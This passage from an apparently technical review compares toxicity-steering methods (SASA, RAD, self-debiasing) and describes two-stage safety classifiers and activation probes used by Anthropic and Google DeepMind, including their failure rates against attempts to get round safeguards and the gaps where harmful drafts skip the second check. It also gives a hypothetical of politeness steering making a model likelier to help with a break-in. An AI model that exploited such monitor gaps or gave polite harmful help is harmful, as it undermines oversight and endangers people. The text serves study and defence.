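| GPT-2 Large | RAD | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | SASA | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7b | No steering | 2.9 | 15.5 |
| Llama-2-7b | RAD | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama-2-7b | SASA | 3.1 | 17.3 |

On Llama-2-7b, SASA added 7% to the running time and RAD added 93%. But Ko and colleagues did not apply optimisations such as reusing earlier computation, which cuts the work of RAD's scorer by about 90% for 20 words with 20 candidates each. If RAD's extra 2.7 hours fell in proportion, its total would be about 3.2 hours, nearly the same as SASA's. Further optimisation might also speed up SASA, so we can't tell from the table which method is faster when both run efficiently.

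On Llama-2-7b, SASA used 0.6 GB more memory than RAD, even though SASA has no separate scorer. RAD added 1.2 GB with either generator, as expected from a scorer of fixed size. SASA added 0.7 GB with GPT-2 Large and 1.8 GB with Llama-2-7b, probably because it has to store the generator's representations for several candidates.

RAD adds proportionally less computation as the generator gets larger. Deng and Raffel estimate that processing one word takes 0.17 billion operations in RAD's scorer, 1.42 billion in GPT-2 Large, 12.89 billion in LLaMA 7B and 128.85 billion in LLaMA 65B. Rating 20 candidates therefore adds 3.4 billion operations per word, whatever the generator. This brings the total to 3.4 times the original computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times for LLaMA 65B.

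The table below extends this count to the self-guided methods, assuming that every method reuses earlier computation and that SASA considers 20 candidates.

| Method | Runs for each new word | Cost with a 7B generator | Cost with a 65B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Generator once, scorer 20 times | 1.26× | 1.03× |
| SASA | Generator once for each candidate | About 20× | About 20× |
| Self-debiasing, one description | Generator twice | 2× | 2× |
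| Self-debiasing, six descriptions | Generator seven times | 7× | 7× |
| Toxification reversal | Generator three times | 3× | 3× |
| Retrained or edited model | Generator once | 1× | 1× |

SASA's measured overhead is 7%, far below the estimated 20-fold increase. Nucleus sampling often keeps fewer than 20 candidates, and a graphics processor can handle several in parallel in about the time it needs for one. A program can also reuse the run for the chosen word, which already contains the scores for the next step. But a busy server normally uses its parallel capacity for other people's requests, so SASA would compete with them and its overhead could be much higher than 7%. Anyone planning a large service should measure the overhead under realistic load.

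For large generators, then, the separate scorer may be the cheaper option, because its cost stays fixed while the cost of extra generator runs grows with the model. Troshin and colleagues have reduced it further with a version of RAD that runs its scorer once per word and rates all the candidates together. The scorer converts the text so far, x, into a list of numbers h(x). Each vocabulary word v already has its own list e(v), and the reward is

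h(x) · u + h(x) · W e(v)

where training sets the vector u and the matrix W. The first term rates the text so far and the second estimates how much the word v would change that rating. Troshin and colleagues trained this faster scorer to reproduce the ratings of Deng and Raffel's original. On both GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, its trade-off curve closely followed that of the slower version.

The saving matters most with a scorer from the generator's own family. TinyLlama has about 1.1 billion parameters and needs roughly 2 billion operations per word. Running it on 20 candidates would add about three times Llama-2-7b's own work, while running it once adds about a sixth. But the faster design can't represent every pattern of rewards. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks certain combinations of first name and surname, where the rating of a surname depends entirely on the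 name before it. The Jigsaw toxicity labels were simple enough for the faster scorer, but other definitions of harm might not be.

Preparation also takes computation. SASA's boundary needs no gradual training, but the generator has to read the comments. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's scorer for five passes, and a training pass takes about three times the arithmetic of reading. Training therefore took about 2.6 billion operations for each word in the collection, compared with 12.9 billion for one reading by a 7B generator. SASA's accuracy levels off at 500,000 comments, and reading that many with a 7B generator takes about as much computation as training RAD's scorer on all two million. With a 65B generator, reading the 500,000 comments would take about 13 times as much computation as training the scorer.

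## Failures on subtle and context-dependent harms

In published tests, the toxicity that these methods have reduced is mostly explicit: swearing, threats and slurs. Implicit toxicity is demeaning or hateful without using any of these. Other text is harmful only because of who says it, what came before it, or what a reader can do with it. Researchers have measured some of the ways self-guided methods fail on such text, while other failures are inferred from how the methods work.

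### Stereotypes leave a weak signal

Self-debiasing suppresses a word only if the prompt that invites toxic text makes that word more likely. Such a prompt may raise a swear word's probability from 0.30 to 0.60, but stereotypes use ordinary words that also fit harmless text, so a stereotyping word might rise only from 0.30 to 0.32. The difference, Δ, is then −0.02, and with λ = 10 the method multiplies the word's weight by exp(−0.2), or 0.82. If every other word keeps its weight, the word's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.26 after renormalization.

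With λ = 100, the factor is exp(−2), or 0.14, and the probability falls to 0.05. But the rule treats all words with the same Δ alike, so a harmless word that rises by two percentage points because the inviting sentence makes the style more informal also loses 86% of its weight. Using the ratio of the probabilities instead of their difference doesn't help, because 0.30/0.32 is 0.94. By Bayes' rule, the word makes the text only about 7% more likely to be toxic, so any rule has little evidence to use.

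SASA has a different weakness, since its steering helps only if the less harmful word has the higher margin. With a high β, even a tiny difference in margin can decide the choice, so if the representations carry no information about a stereotype, SASA would choose between the words almost arbitrarily. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that SASA may do worse when the language model can't distinguish subtle attributes related to toxicity, especially if the model is small. They did not test SASA on implicit hate, so the size of the problem is unknown.

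Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data tends to make its output less toxic, but it can also further weaken the internal signal that self-guided methods rely on. Welbl and colleagues trained a linear toxicity classifier on the representations of their own language model, much as SASA does. The classifier's F1 score was 0.78 for the standard model and 0.73 for a version trained only on the 22% of documents that Perspective rated least toxic.

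### Stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* tests directly for stereotyping with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a few words, where one sentence is more stereotyping than the other. One pair, for example, makes the same unkind claim about the attractiveness of fat people and of thin people. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50.

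Schick and colleagues ran the test on BERT and RoBERTa, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They steered the models against one type of bias at a time, naming it in the prompt. Each cell shows the score before and after self-debiasing.

| Type of bias | RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 64.2 → 52.3 | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 |
| Gender | 58.4 → 54.2 | 58.0 → 51.9 | 55.3 → 54.2 |
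| Occupation | 66.9 → 64.5 | 59.9 → 60.5 | 56.4 → 51.2 |
| Nationality | 66.7 → 66.0 | 62.9 → 53.5 | 52.2 → 50.1 |
| Religion | 74.3 → 67.7 | 71.4 → 66.7 | 68.6 → 66.7 |
| Age | 71.3 → 64.4 | 55.2 → 48.3 | 55.2 → 57.5 |
| Sexual orientation | 64.3 → 67.9 | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 |
| Physical appearance | 73.0 → 58.7 | 63.5 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 61.9 |
| Disability | 70.0 → 63.3 | 61.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 75.0 |
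| All pairs | 65.5 → 58.8 | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 |

Self-debiasing reduced the overall preference for stereotypes in all three models. RoBERTa improved most, and Schick and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on more biased text and could therefore recognise bias better. But the score for sexual orientation got worse in every model, and BERT-base's score for disability also got worse.

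The samples are small. The percentages for sexual orientation imply about 84 pairs, so the change is about three pairs each for BERT-large and RoBERTa and about eight for BERT-base. All three models were also tested on the same pairs, so their results aren't independent.

Schick and colleagues point to a possible cause in the test itself. In one pair, the first sentence calls gay men untrustworthy and the second says the same of straight men. Both attack people for their sexual orientation, so self-debiasing should make both less likely. Suppose the log-likelihoods are −41 for the more stereotyping sentence and −40 for the other, and self-debiasing lowers them to −42 and −43. Both sentences have become less likely, but the more stereotyping one is now the more likely of the two, so the model's score gets worse.

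The scores therefore aren't evidence that self-debiasing would make a model write more hostile text about gay people. But they show that the average can improve even when one category doesn't, so a developer should test each group separately.

### Choosing words before the sentence is complete

BERT and RoBERTa process a whole sentence, but a model generating text has only the words so far. Schick and colleagues note that a word can look undesirable at that point but be unproblematic once the sentence is complete. In "Some people say that immigrants are lazy, but the figures show the opposite", suppressing "lazy" prevents the rebuttal.

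Steering word by word can also act too late. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives an example of implicit hate that says most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. "Poor" and "because" could both appear in an ordinary sentence about wages. Once the text reaches "because they don't value", the likely next words include "education", "work" and "family", and each completes a demeaning generalisation. A program that steers word by word can choose among them but can't go back and change what follows "poor".

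Beam search partly avoids this by keeping several unfinished texts and dropping those that turn out badly. RAD's scorer may also have some ability to predict how a text will continue because, unlike SASA's boundary, it was trained on unfinished comments. No one has tested whether this difference makes SASA worse at anticipating stereotypes.

In *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) compared a model's ability to judge complete text with its ability to steer unfinished text. They repeated Schick and colleagues' experiments on GPT2-XL and added two attributes, insults and political bias. They scored political bias with a different tool, the Bipartisan Press API, on sentences containing political keywords. The table shows how accurately the model diagnosed each attribute in finished text and how much self-debiasing lowered the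 attribute's average score.

| Attribute | Self-diagnosis accuracy | Score before and after steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 68% | 0.49 → 0.28 | −43% |
| Severe toxicity | 67% | 0.18 → 0.07 | −63% |
| Sexually explicit | 67% | 0.25 → 0.15 | −41% |
| Threat | 62% | 0.09 → 0.04 | −54% |
| Identity attack | 61% | 0.10 → 0.05 | −53% |
| Profanity | 66% | 0.40 → 0.21 | −47% |
| Insult | 72% | 0.29 → 0.21 | −27% |
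| Political bias | 63% | 0.26 → 0.21 | −21% |

GPT2-XL diagnosed insults more accurately than any other attribute, but steering reduced them by only 27%. It was worst at diagnosing identity attacks, which fell by 53%. Accurately detecting an attribute in finished text therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will reduce it much. Threats started with much lower scores and still fell by more than half, so low starting scores don't explain the small reductions.

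Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call trigger words. Self-debiasing made certain words much rarer, which works well for profanity because the words themselves are the problem, but political bias remains when the wording changes. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that Trump was not a man of his word. The steered model avoided the name and wrote that "the president" had no idea what he was talking about, and the political-bias score rose. They conclude that the algorithm censors explicit language but doesn't remove bias.

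Perspective's score can also fall while the text remains harmful. After a prompt that insulted a feminist, the steered continuation contained no swearing and its insult score dropped sharply, but Kumar and colleagues still judged the text offensive to feminists.

The comparison for political bias is weaker than the one for insults. Perspective scored insults along with the original six attributes, but the political bias scores come from another API and pass through a curve that Kumar and colleagues fitted, so a 21% fall may not mean the same as a 21% fall in a Perspective score. The experiment also can't show which of the two mechanisms described so far made steering fail. The inviting prompt may have changed the word probabilities too little, or the meaning may have emerged only over several words.

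### Quoted speech

Ko and colleagues published four failures of SASA with Llama-2-7b, all continuations that Perspective rated as toxic. Three report someone else's words. In one, the writer complains about seeing a vulgar insult in a newsfeed. In another, a musician apologises for having been a "total douchebag". The third lists what a gang shouted at people. The fourth uses a swear word about automated telephone voices and attacks no one.

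It's unclear whether these are failures of SASA or of the grader. Ko and colleagues call the apology debatable. An accurate news summary has to include or paraphrase the abuse the gang shouted, since replacing it with something polite would mislead the reader. Ko and colleagues suggest adding a word filter to avoid output with a single curse word. On the challenging prompts, such a filter lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178, but it removes the word from apologies as well as attacks.

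A model can repeat a stereotype in polite language and attribute it to "many experts." Ko and colleagues chose their examples from texts that Perspective had flagged, so those examples can't reveal this kind of failure.

### Earlier turns in a conversation

Whether a reply is hateful can depend on the conversation. "Yes, all of them" is harmless as an answer to a question about which files to delete, but hateful if the question was whether members of a religion are criminals.

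To measure how often context changes people's judgments, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had annotators label posts from Wikipedia discussions with and without the discussion title and the previous post. In one experiment, 5% of the posts received the opposite label when annotators had no context. A scorer that perfectly reproduced the context-free labels would therefore be wrong about those posts.

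The studies disagree about whether context more often changes a label to toxic or to non-toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on 250 posts, probably the same one, in which most of the changed labels went from non-toxic to toxic once annotators saw the context, though that would be only about a dozen posts. In the 2021 paper's own data, context mainly corrected labels from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding conversation was usually neutral or friendly. A method that ignores context can therefore miss abuse and suppress harmless replies, and which error is more common depends on the conversations.

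Giving a classifier the context doesn't necessarily help. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several classifiers and several ways of adding the previous post, and found no evidence of better performance. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the existing datasets, which contain too few posts whose toxicity depends on context for a classifier to learn much from it.

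This explanation probably applies to SASA too. The generator's representation of a reply can include everything said earlier in the conversation. But Ko and colleagues fitted the boundary to individual Jigsaw comments, so the labels contain little information about how an earlier turn changes a reply's meaning.

Self-debiasing may have an advantage here because it needs no labelled comments and runs both prompts on the whole conversation. Suppose that after the question about criminals, "Yes" has a probability of 0.4 under the ordinary prompt and 0.7 under the prompt that invites toxic text. Then Δ is −0.3, and with λ = 10 "Yes" keeps only 5% of its weight, though the word itself isn't toxic. After the question about files, the inviting prompt might barely change the probability of "Yes". A list of banned words couldn't make this distinction. However, the published tests use single prompts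 from web pages, not conversations, so this advantage is still a prediction.

### Dialect and identity terms

Detoxification can also suppress harmless text by or about minority groups. The best evidence comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured how well the steered model predicted existing non-toxic tweets. One set of tweets was in African-American English, another contained equivalents in white-aligned English (the variety associated with white Americans), and a third mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

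One of the methods, PPLM, trains a classifier on the generator's hidden states and uses it to adjust those states during generation. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on those with identity terms, so the steered model became much worse at predicting harmless text about minorities.

With GeDi, the effect grew with steering strength. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare steered and unsteered continuations. For prompts in African-American English, the steered continuations fitted the topic less well with every method, and crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for topic fit only half as often as they did for prompts in white-aligned English.

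Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so identity terms are unusually common in comments labeled toxic. A classifier can learn to treat the dialect or the identity terms themselves as signs of toxicity.

That study did not include SASA, but PPLM is a similar method. Both use the generator's internal representations and Jigsaw's labelled comments, so SASA may well have the same bias. Its definition of toxicity could make the bias stronger. Xu and colleagues left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, whereas SASA's toxic class includes every comment with a label above zero. If a few annotators mistake a dialect for toxicity, the comments they mislabel end up in that class. However, PPLM's exact figures may not apply to SASA,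 because SASA changes word probabilities rather than hidden states.

Self-debiasing avoids biased labels, but biased associations in the language model can still affect it. One of its descriptions mentions hateful language "targeting someone because of their identity", which may make identity terms more likely whatever the text is about. If the description raises the probability of "gay" from 0.01 to 0.06, then with λ = 100 the method cuts the word's weight by 99%, even in a friendly story. Xu and colleagues expect prompt-based steering methods to show the same kinds of bias, but they did not test one.

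Perspective, the usual grader, makes these effects hard to see. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English to prompt a standard model and one trained on strictly filtered text. Perspective put the filtered model's toxic rate at 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap, giving average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. Of the filtered model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

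Perplexity can miss the damage as well. Welbl and colleagues consider a filter that generates whole texts and accepts each with a probability of at least ε. A text's new likelihood is then at least ε times its old one, so its log-likelihood falls by at most −ln ε. Spread over n tokens, the loss per token rises by no more than

−(ln ε) / n

Suppose the filter rejects 99% of texts about actresses and accepts everything else. For a 100-token text, the loss rises by at most 0.046 per token, so perplexity rises by less than 5%. A small rise in perplexity therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is evidence of it. A developer should also count how often the steered model mentions each group and read a sample of those texts.

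### Reclaimed words and the identity of the speaker

Some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves without hostility. A method that uses only the text can't determine whether the speaker belongs to the group unless the conversation contains that information. Annotators have the same difficulty, and Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that some of their annotators may not have known that African-Americans reclaim offensive terms.

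Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own, so its output should not include reclaimed terms even where members of the group they refer to could use them safely. This is a reasonable default for a chatbot speaking in its own voice, but it doesn't suit a model that translates an interview or helps a novelist write dialogue. Welbl and colleagues accept that their approach would be wrong for some applications.

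Suppressing the word causes problems in those applications, but so does allowing it everywhere. Neither the SASA paper nor the self-debiasing paper reports a test on reclaimed words. Self-debiasing gives users more direct control. Schick and colleagues point out that its descriptions can permit one kind of language and suppress others, as in crime fiction, where violent language may be legitimate. A developer could leave profanity out of the descriptions for a translation tool, but this would also permit hostile uses of the same words.

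### Polite help with something dangerous

A polite explanation of how to poison someone may lie well inside SASA's non-toxic region, because toxicity labels describe how insulting or unpleasant a comment is, not what a reader could do with it.

Steering towards politeness could even make the model more likely to help with harmful requests. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the model's two candidates for the first word are "Certainly", with a margin of 1.5, and "No", with a margin of 0.5. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and with β = 10 SASA multiplies the odds of "Certainly" against "No" by about 100. These margins are invented, and a real classifier might rate a refusal higher, but the toxicity labels don't ensure that it would.

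Ko and colleagues tested SASA on AttaQ, the set of questions meant to draw harmful answers, but scored the answers only with Perspective. The low toxicity scores show that the answers became less abusive, but not whether they contained fewer usable instructions. To find that out, a person or a model would have to read each question along with its answer and judge whether the answer would help someone do harm.

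Different labels might improve the signal. Ko and colleagues note that a developer can change the attribute SASA targets without retraining the generator, so it should be possible to fit a boundary to answers labelled helpful or harmful, though they report no such test. That boundary would have to distinguish between nearly identical technical sentences, some safe to publish and some not, which may be harder than recognising abuse.

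### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and other old models. Newer models can be very good at recognising implicit hate. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated ToxiGen's hateful and harmless sentences almost perfectly. If a generator can recognise a stereotype, its own signal might be strong enough to steer its output away from it.

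Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They had GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, judge 7,838 human-labelled, machine-written texts about 34 identity groups. Given only instructions, it had an F1 score for hate of 0.865. This matched the 0.864 of TweetHate, a classifier trained for the task and the best specialised detector in the original study.

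However, GPT-5-mini and TweetHate made different errors. GPT-5-mini found 92% of the hateful texts, but 18% of the texts it flagged were not hateful, compared with 11% for TweetHate. A generator that relied on GPT-5-mini's classifications would miss little hateful text but would suppress more harmless text than one that relied on TweetHate's.

Its accuracy also varied with the group each text discussed. The F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.955 for Mormons, but only 0.754 for Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people. F1 depends partly on how much hate each set contains, so the gaps don't exactly measure differences in ability. They are still too large for an overall score to safely justify dropping a separate check.

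Newer models also seem less willing to write hate on request. Becker and colleagues asked nine models for hateful and harmless statements, including with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no text that the judge labelled hateful in 1,836 attempts each, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, produced 1,253 such texts. But refusing such a request is different from avoiding a stereotype in a story, where nothing prompts a refusal because the user hasn't asked for a stereotype.

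Many current systems still struggle to detect subtle hostility. Becker and colleagues cite SoftHateBench, a test built from hostile arguments that comply with a platform's written rules. Many systems that detect explicit hate failed on it. Detection scores also measure performance only on complete texts. Kumar and colleagues' results on insults show that a model can recognise a harm fairly well and still fail to avoid it when generating text word by word. Repeating their experiment on a current model would show whether that gap has closed.

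Schick and colleagues developed self-debiasing partly because many languages lack large labelled datasets, but they tested it only in English. The inviting prompt may be less effective in languages the model knows less well. Becker and colleagues cite SEA-HateCheck, which showed persistent failures in Southeast Asian languages with little training data, especially on slang and implicit hate. They also note that prompted multilingual models still often do worse on real-world data than smaller classifiers trained for the task. For such languages, a separate scorer may be better if labelled data exists to train it.

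### Do separate scorers do better?

A separate scorer isn't necessarily better on harder cases. The clearest direct comparison comes from Ko and colleagues, who report the rate of each kind of toxicity, as measured by Perspective, for RAD and SASA on Llama-2-7b with the challenging prompts. Both methods used β = 500 and reached nearly the same perplexity.

| Kind of toxicity | No steering | RAD | SASA |
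|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.929 | 0.392 | 0.380 |
| Insult | 0.760 | 0.224 | 0.181 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.292 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Identity attack | 0.249 | 0.044 | 0.017 |
| Threat | 0.308 | 0.099 | 0.024 |

SASA and RAD produce profanity at almost the same rate, but SASA's rate for threats is a quarter of RAD's, and its rate for identity attacks is less than half. Profanity depends mostly on individual words, while people can threaten someone in everyday language. The difference may arise because a model with 7 billion parameters represents meaning better than a scorer with 124 million, in which case a larger scorer might remove it. The result covers only the threats and attacks that Perspective detects, so it provides little evidence about implicit hate.

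Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, a method that uses separate scorers, on prompts meant to draw out implicit hate. They steered GPT-2 Small with Liu and colleagues' expert and anti-expert. All the steered continuations scored below 0.5 on Perspective for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 98.5% for the implicit-hate prompts from ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate.

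The drop of 1.5 points is hard to interpret. ToxiGen continuations could run to 30 tokens, compared with 20 on RealToxicityPrompts, so they had more chances to become toxic. More importantly, Perspective may miss the polite stereotypes that ToxiGen is meant to elicit. The true failure rate could be much higher than 1.5%, and measuring it would require human readers or a better grader.

GeDi's separate scorer had the same dialect bias as PPLM's classifier, which reads the generator's own states, because both learned it from Jigsaw's labels. Replacing SASA with RAD would likewise keep most of the training data's blind spots, since both methods learn from the same two million comments.

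Changing the labels may therefore matter more than changing the model that learns from them. For example, Xenos and colleagues released a dataset of 10,000 posts, each labelled both with and without the previous post shown. A developer could use it to train a small scorer or to fit a boundary on the generator's representations. But if context changes only about 5% of the labels, as in the earlier Wikipedia experiment, either method would have only about 500 examples of a previous post changing a label.

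## Combining the model's own signal with a separate scorer

Although RAD and SASA share blind spots, they may make different mistakes on individual texts. A developer can use either the model's own signal or a separate scorer alone, or run the model's own signal on every text and send only the doubtful ones to the scorer. The choice depends largely on how often both methods miss the same text.

So far these signals have mostly steered word choice. The program can also use them to check drafts, then block or rewrite any that it flags.

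### How many harmful drafts get past two checks

In a hypothetical example, a model writes a million drafts, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the model's own signal and a separate scorer each miss 10% of the harmful ones. Either check alone lets 1,000 through. If the program runs both checks on every draft and blocks anything that either one flags, a harmful draft gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 1,000 drafts that the first missed, so 100 get through. If it misses half of those 1,000, 500 get through. If it misses all of them, it adds computation without blocking any more harmful drafts.

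Running a second check on everything is expensive. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, studied cheaper arrangements at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They calculate the cost of a two-stage check as

C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two checks and f is the share of harmless texts that the first sends on to the second. Harmful texts are too rare to affect the cost much. They estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. For a check that reuses the generator's own representations, they assume 0.1%. If 5% of the drafts go to the second check, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%.

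The disadvantage is that the second check can't catch a harmful draft it never receives. Suppose the first check identifies 9,000 of 10,000 harmful drafts, and the program blocks them. Of the remaining 1,000, 800 have doubtful scores and go to the second check, while 200 have scores in the clearly harmless range and go straight to the user.

| Arrangement | Harmful drafts missed, independent errors | Harmful drafts missed, second check misses half | Added cost |
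|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own signal alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Separate scorer alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Both on every draft | 100 | 500 | 25.1% |
| Separate scorer on the doubtful 5% | 280 | 600 | 1.35% |

In the last arrangement, the separate scorer checks 50,000 drafts and catches 720 or 400 that would otherwise have reached users, or one for every 69 or 125 drafts. A second scorer is therefore worth using to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first check.

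Blocking every draft that either check flags can increase false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless drafts, the program could block up to 2% of them. A two-stage check can avoid this by letting the second check clear drafts that the first flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that two stages sometimes did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone. They think this is because the stages made different errors, so the first removed many of the second's false alarms but few of its correct catches. They warn that the gain may disappear when people deliberately look for text that the first stage passes.

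If SASA has steered the drafts, its margin would be a poor way to choose the doubtful ones for a second check. Steering favours words with high margins, so abuse that the boundary misclassifies will often have a high margin and not get that check. Another signal, such as self-diagnosis, would be a safer first check on these drafts.

### Measuring the overlap

Assuming that the two checks err independently usually underestimates how many harmful drafts get past both, because some text is hard for any check. Suppose half of the 10,000 harmful drafts are explicit and both checks catch all of those. Each check misses 20% of the other 5,000, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if the errors on these harder drafts are independent, 4% of them, or 200 drafts, get past both checks. That is twice the 100 expected if errors were independent across all 10,000.

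To measure the overlap, a developer can run both checks on human-labeled texts, using the thresholds planned for the product, and calculate the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses. If the first check missed 100 of 1,000 harmful texts and the second missed 50 of those 100, the estimate would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The developer should repeat the calculation for each language and kind of harm, since a low average overlap can hide a category in which the checks often miss the same texts.

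The labelled set also needs harmless texts, because a second check that flags almost everything will catch most of the first check's misses but also block a lot of acceptable text. For a two-stage check, the developer should count how many of the first check's misses fall outside the doubtful range, since those never reach the second check.

Neither the SASA paper nor the RAD paper reports the overlap between the two methods, so published results don't yet show how much RAD's scorer would add to SASA.

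### Word filters and clean training text

A list of banned words is the easiest addition to a self-guided method. When Ko and colleagues set the probability of 403 words to zero, SASA's average maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178 at β = 500, but perplexity rose from 7.20 to 19.66.

The filter therefore reduced fluency much more than SASA did for the same reduction in toxicity. For each 0.01 reduction, the filter added about 0.50 to perplexity, while SASA added about 0.04. Many of these prompts end where an obscenity would fit, so banning the obvious words may force the model to choose very unlikely ones.

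The results in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* allow a rough test of whether self-debiasing (at λ = 10) and a word filter remove some of the same text. If each removed the same proportion of unwanted text with or without the other, using both would lower the average rate of unwanted attributes from 39.4% to 19.9%. The measured rate was 22.2%, so the two methods partly overlap. For threats, adding the filter did not lower the rate, which was 11.3% with self-debiasing alone and 11.7% with both.

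The effects of further training on clean text and self-debiasing overlapped less. The same calculation predicts 24.0% for that combination, close to the measured 25.0%. But self-debiasing alone at λ = 50 did better than either combination, with perplexity only 0.3 higher than self-debiasing with clean training. A developer should therefore check whether a stronger setting of the first method would do as well before adding a second.

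### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

The most detailed evidence on combining a model's own signal with a separate classifier comes from work on preventing dangerous help, not toxicity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a small classifier on the model's internal representations. SASA's boundary is also a linear probe, but it uses only one layer. Anthropic's probe uses every layer and was less accurate with fewer.

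A probe adds almost no computation because it uses representations the generator has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the separate 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge unfinished text, although its training labels describe whole exchanges between a user and the model. Suppose a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for that opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each position t by

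w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z)

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, a higher score means more harmful, and the sum covers all scored positions. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the harm appears. SASA's boundary learned only from the ends of comments, so a similar procedure might improve its scores for unfinished sentences.

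Researchers compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get round Claude's safeguards. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a reason to have a second check before refusing.

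The two separate classifiers' scores also correlated more with each other than the larger one's did with the probe's. All three learned from much the same data, so a scorer that uses the generator's representations can make partly different errors even without different labels. This is encouraging for combining SASA with RAD. However, the correlation was calculated over all the exchanges, not only the ones a classifier missed, so it doesn't show how many harmful texts would get past both scorers.

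In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk failure is an attack method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
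|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One separate classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small separate classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and separate classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by a factor of eight when the probe replaced the small separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers found one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts, but at the previous system's failure rate they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time.

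The probe still depends on outside supervision, because its training labels came from a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Labels from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about equally well. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, Anthropic has kept this design for newer models and uses a probe followed by a separate classifier for cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

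In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on only 3,175 examples to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings contributed to probes that Google now runs in its Gemini products. The probes classify users' prompts, not the model's replies.

The table compares two of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model given written instructions for the task. The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. The selected probe is a small neural network that looks for the highest-scoring passage.

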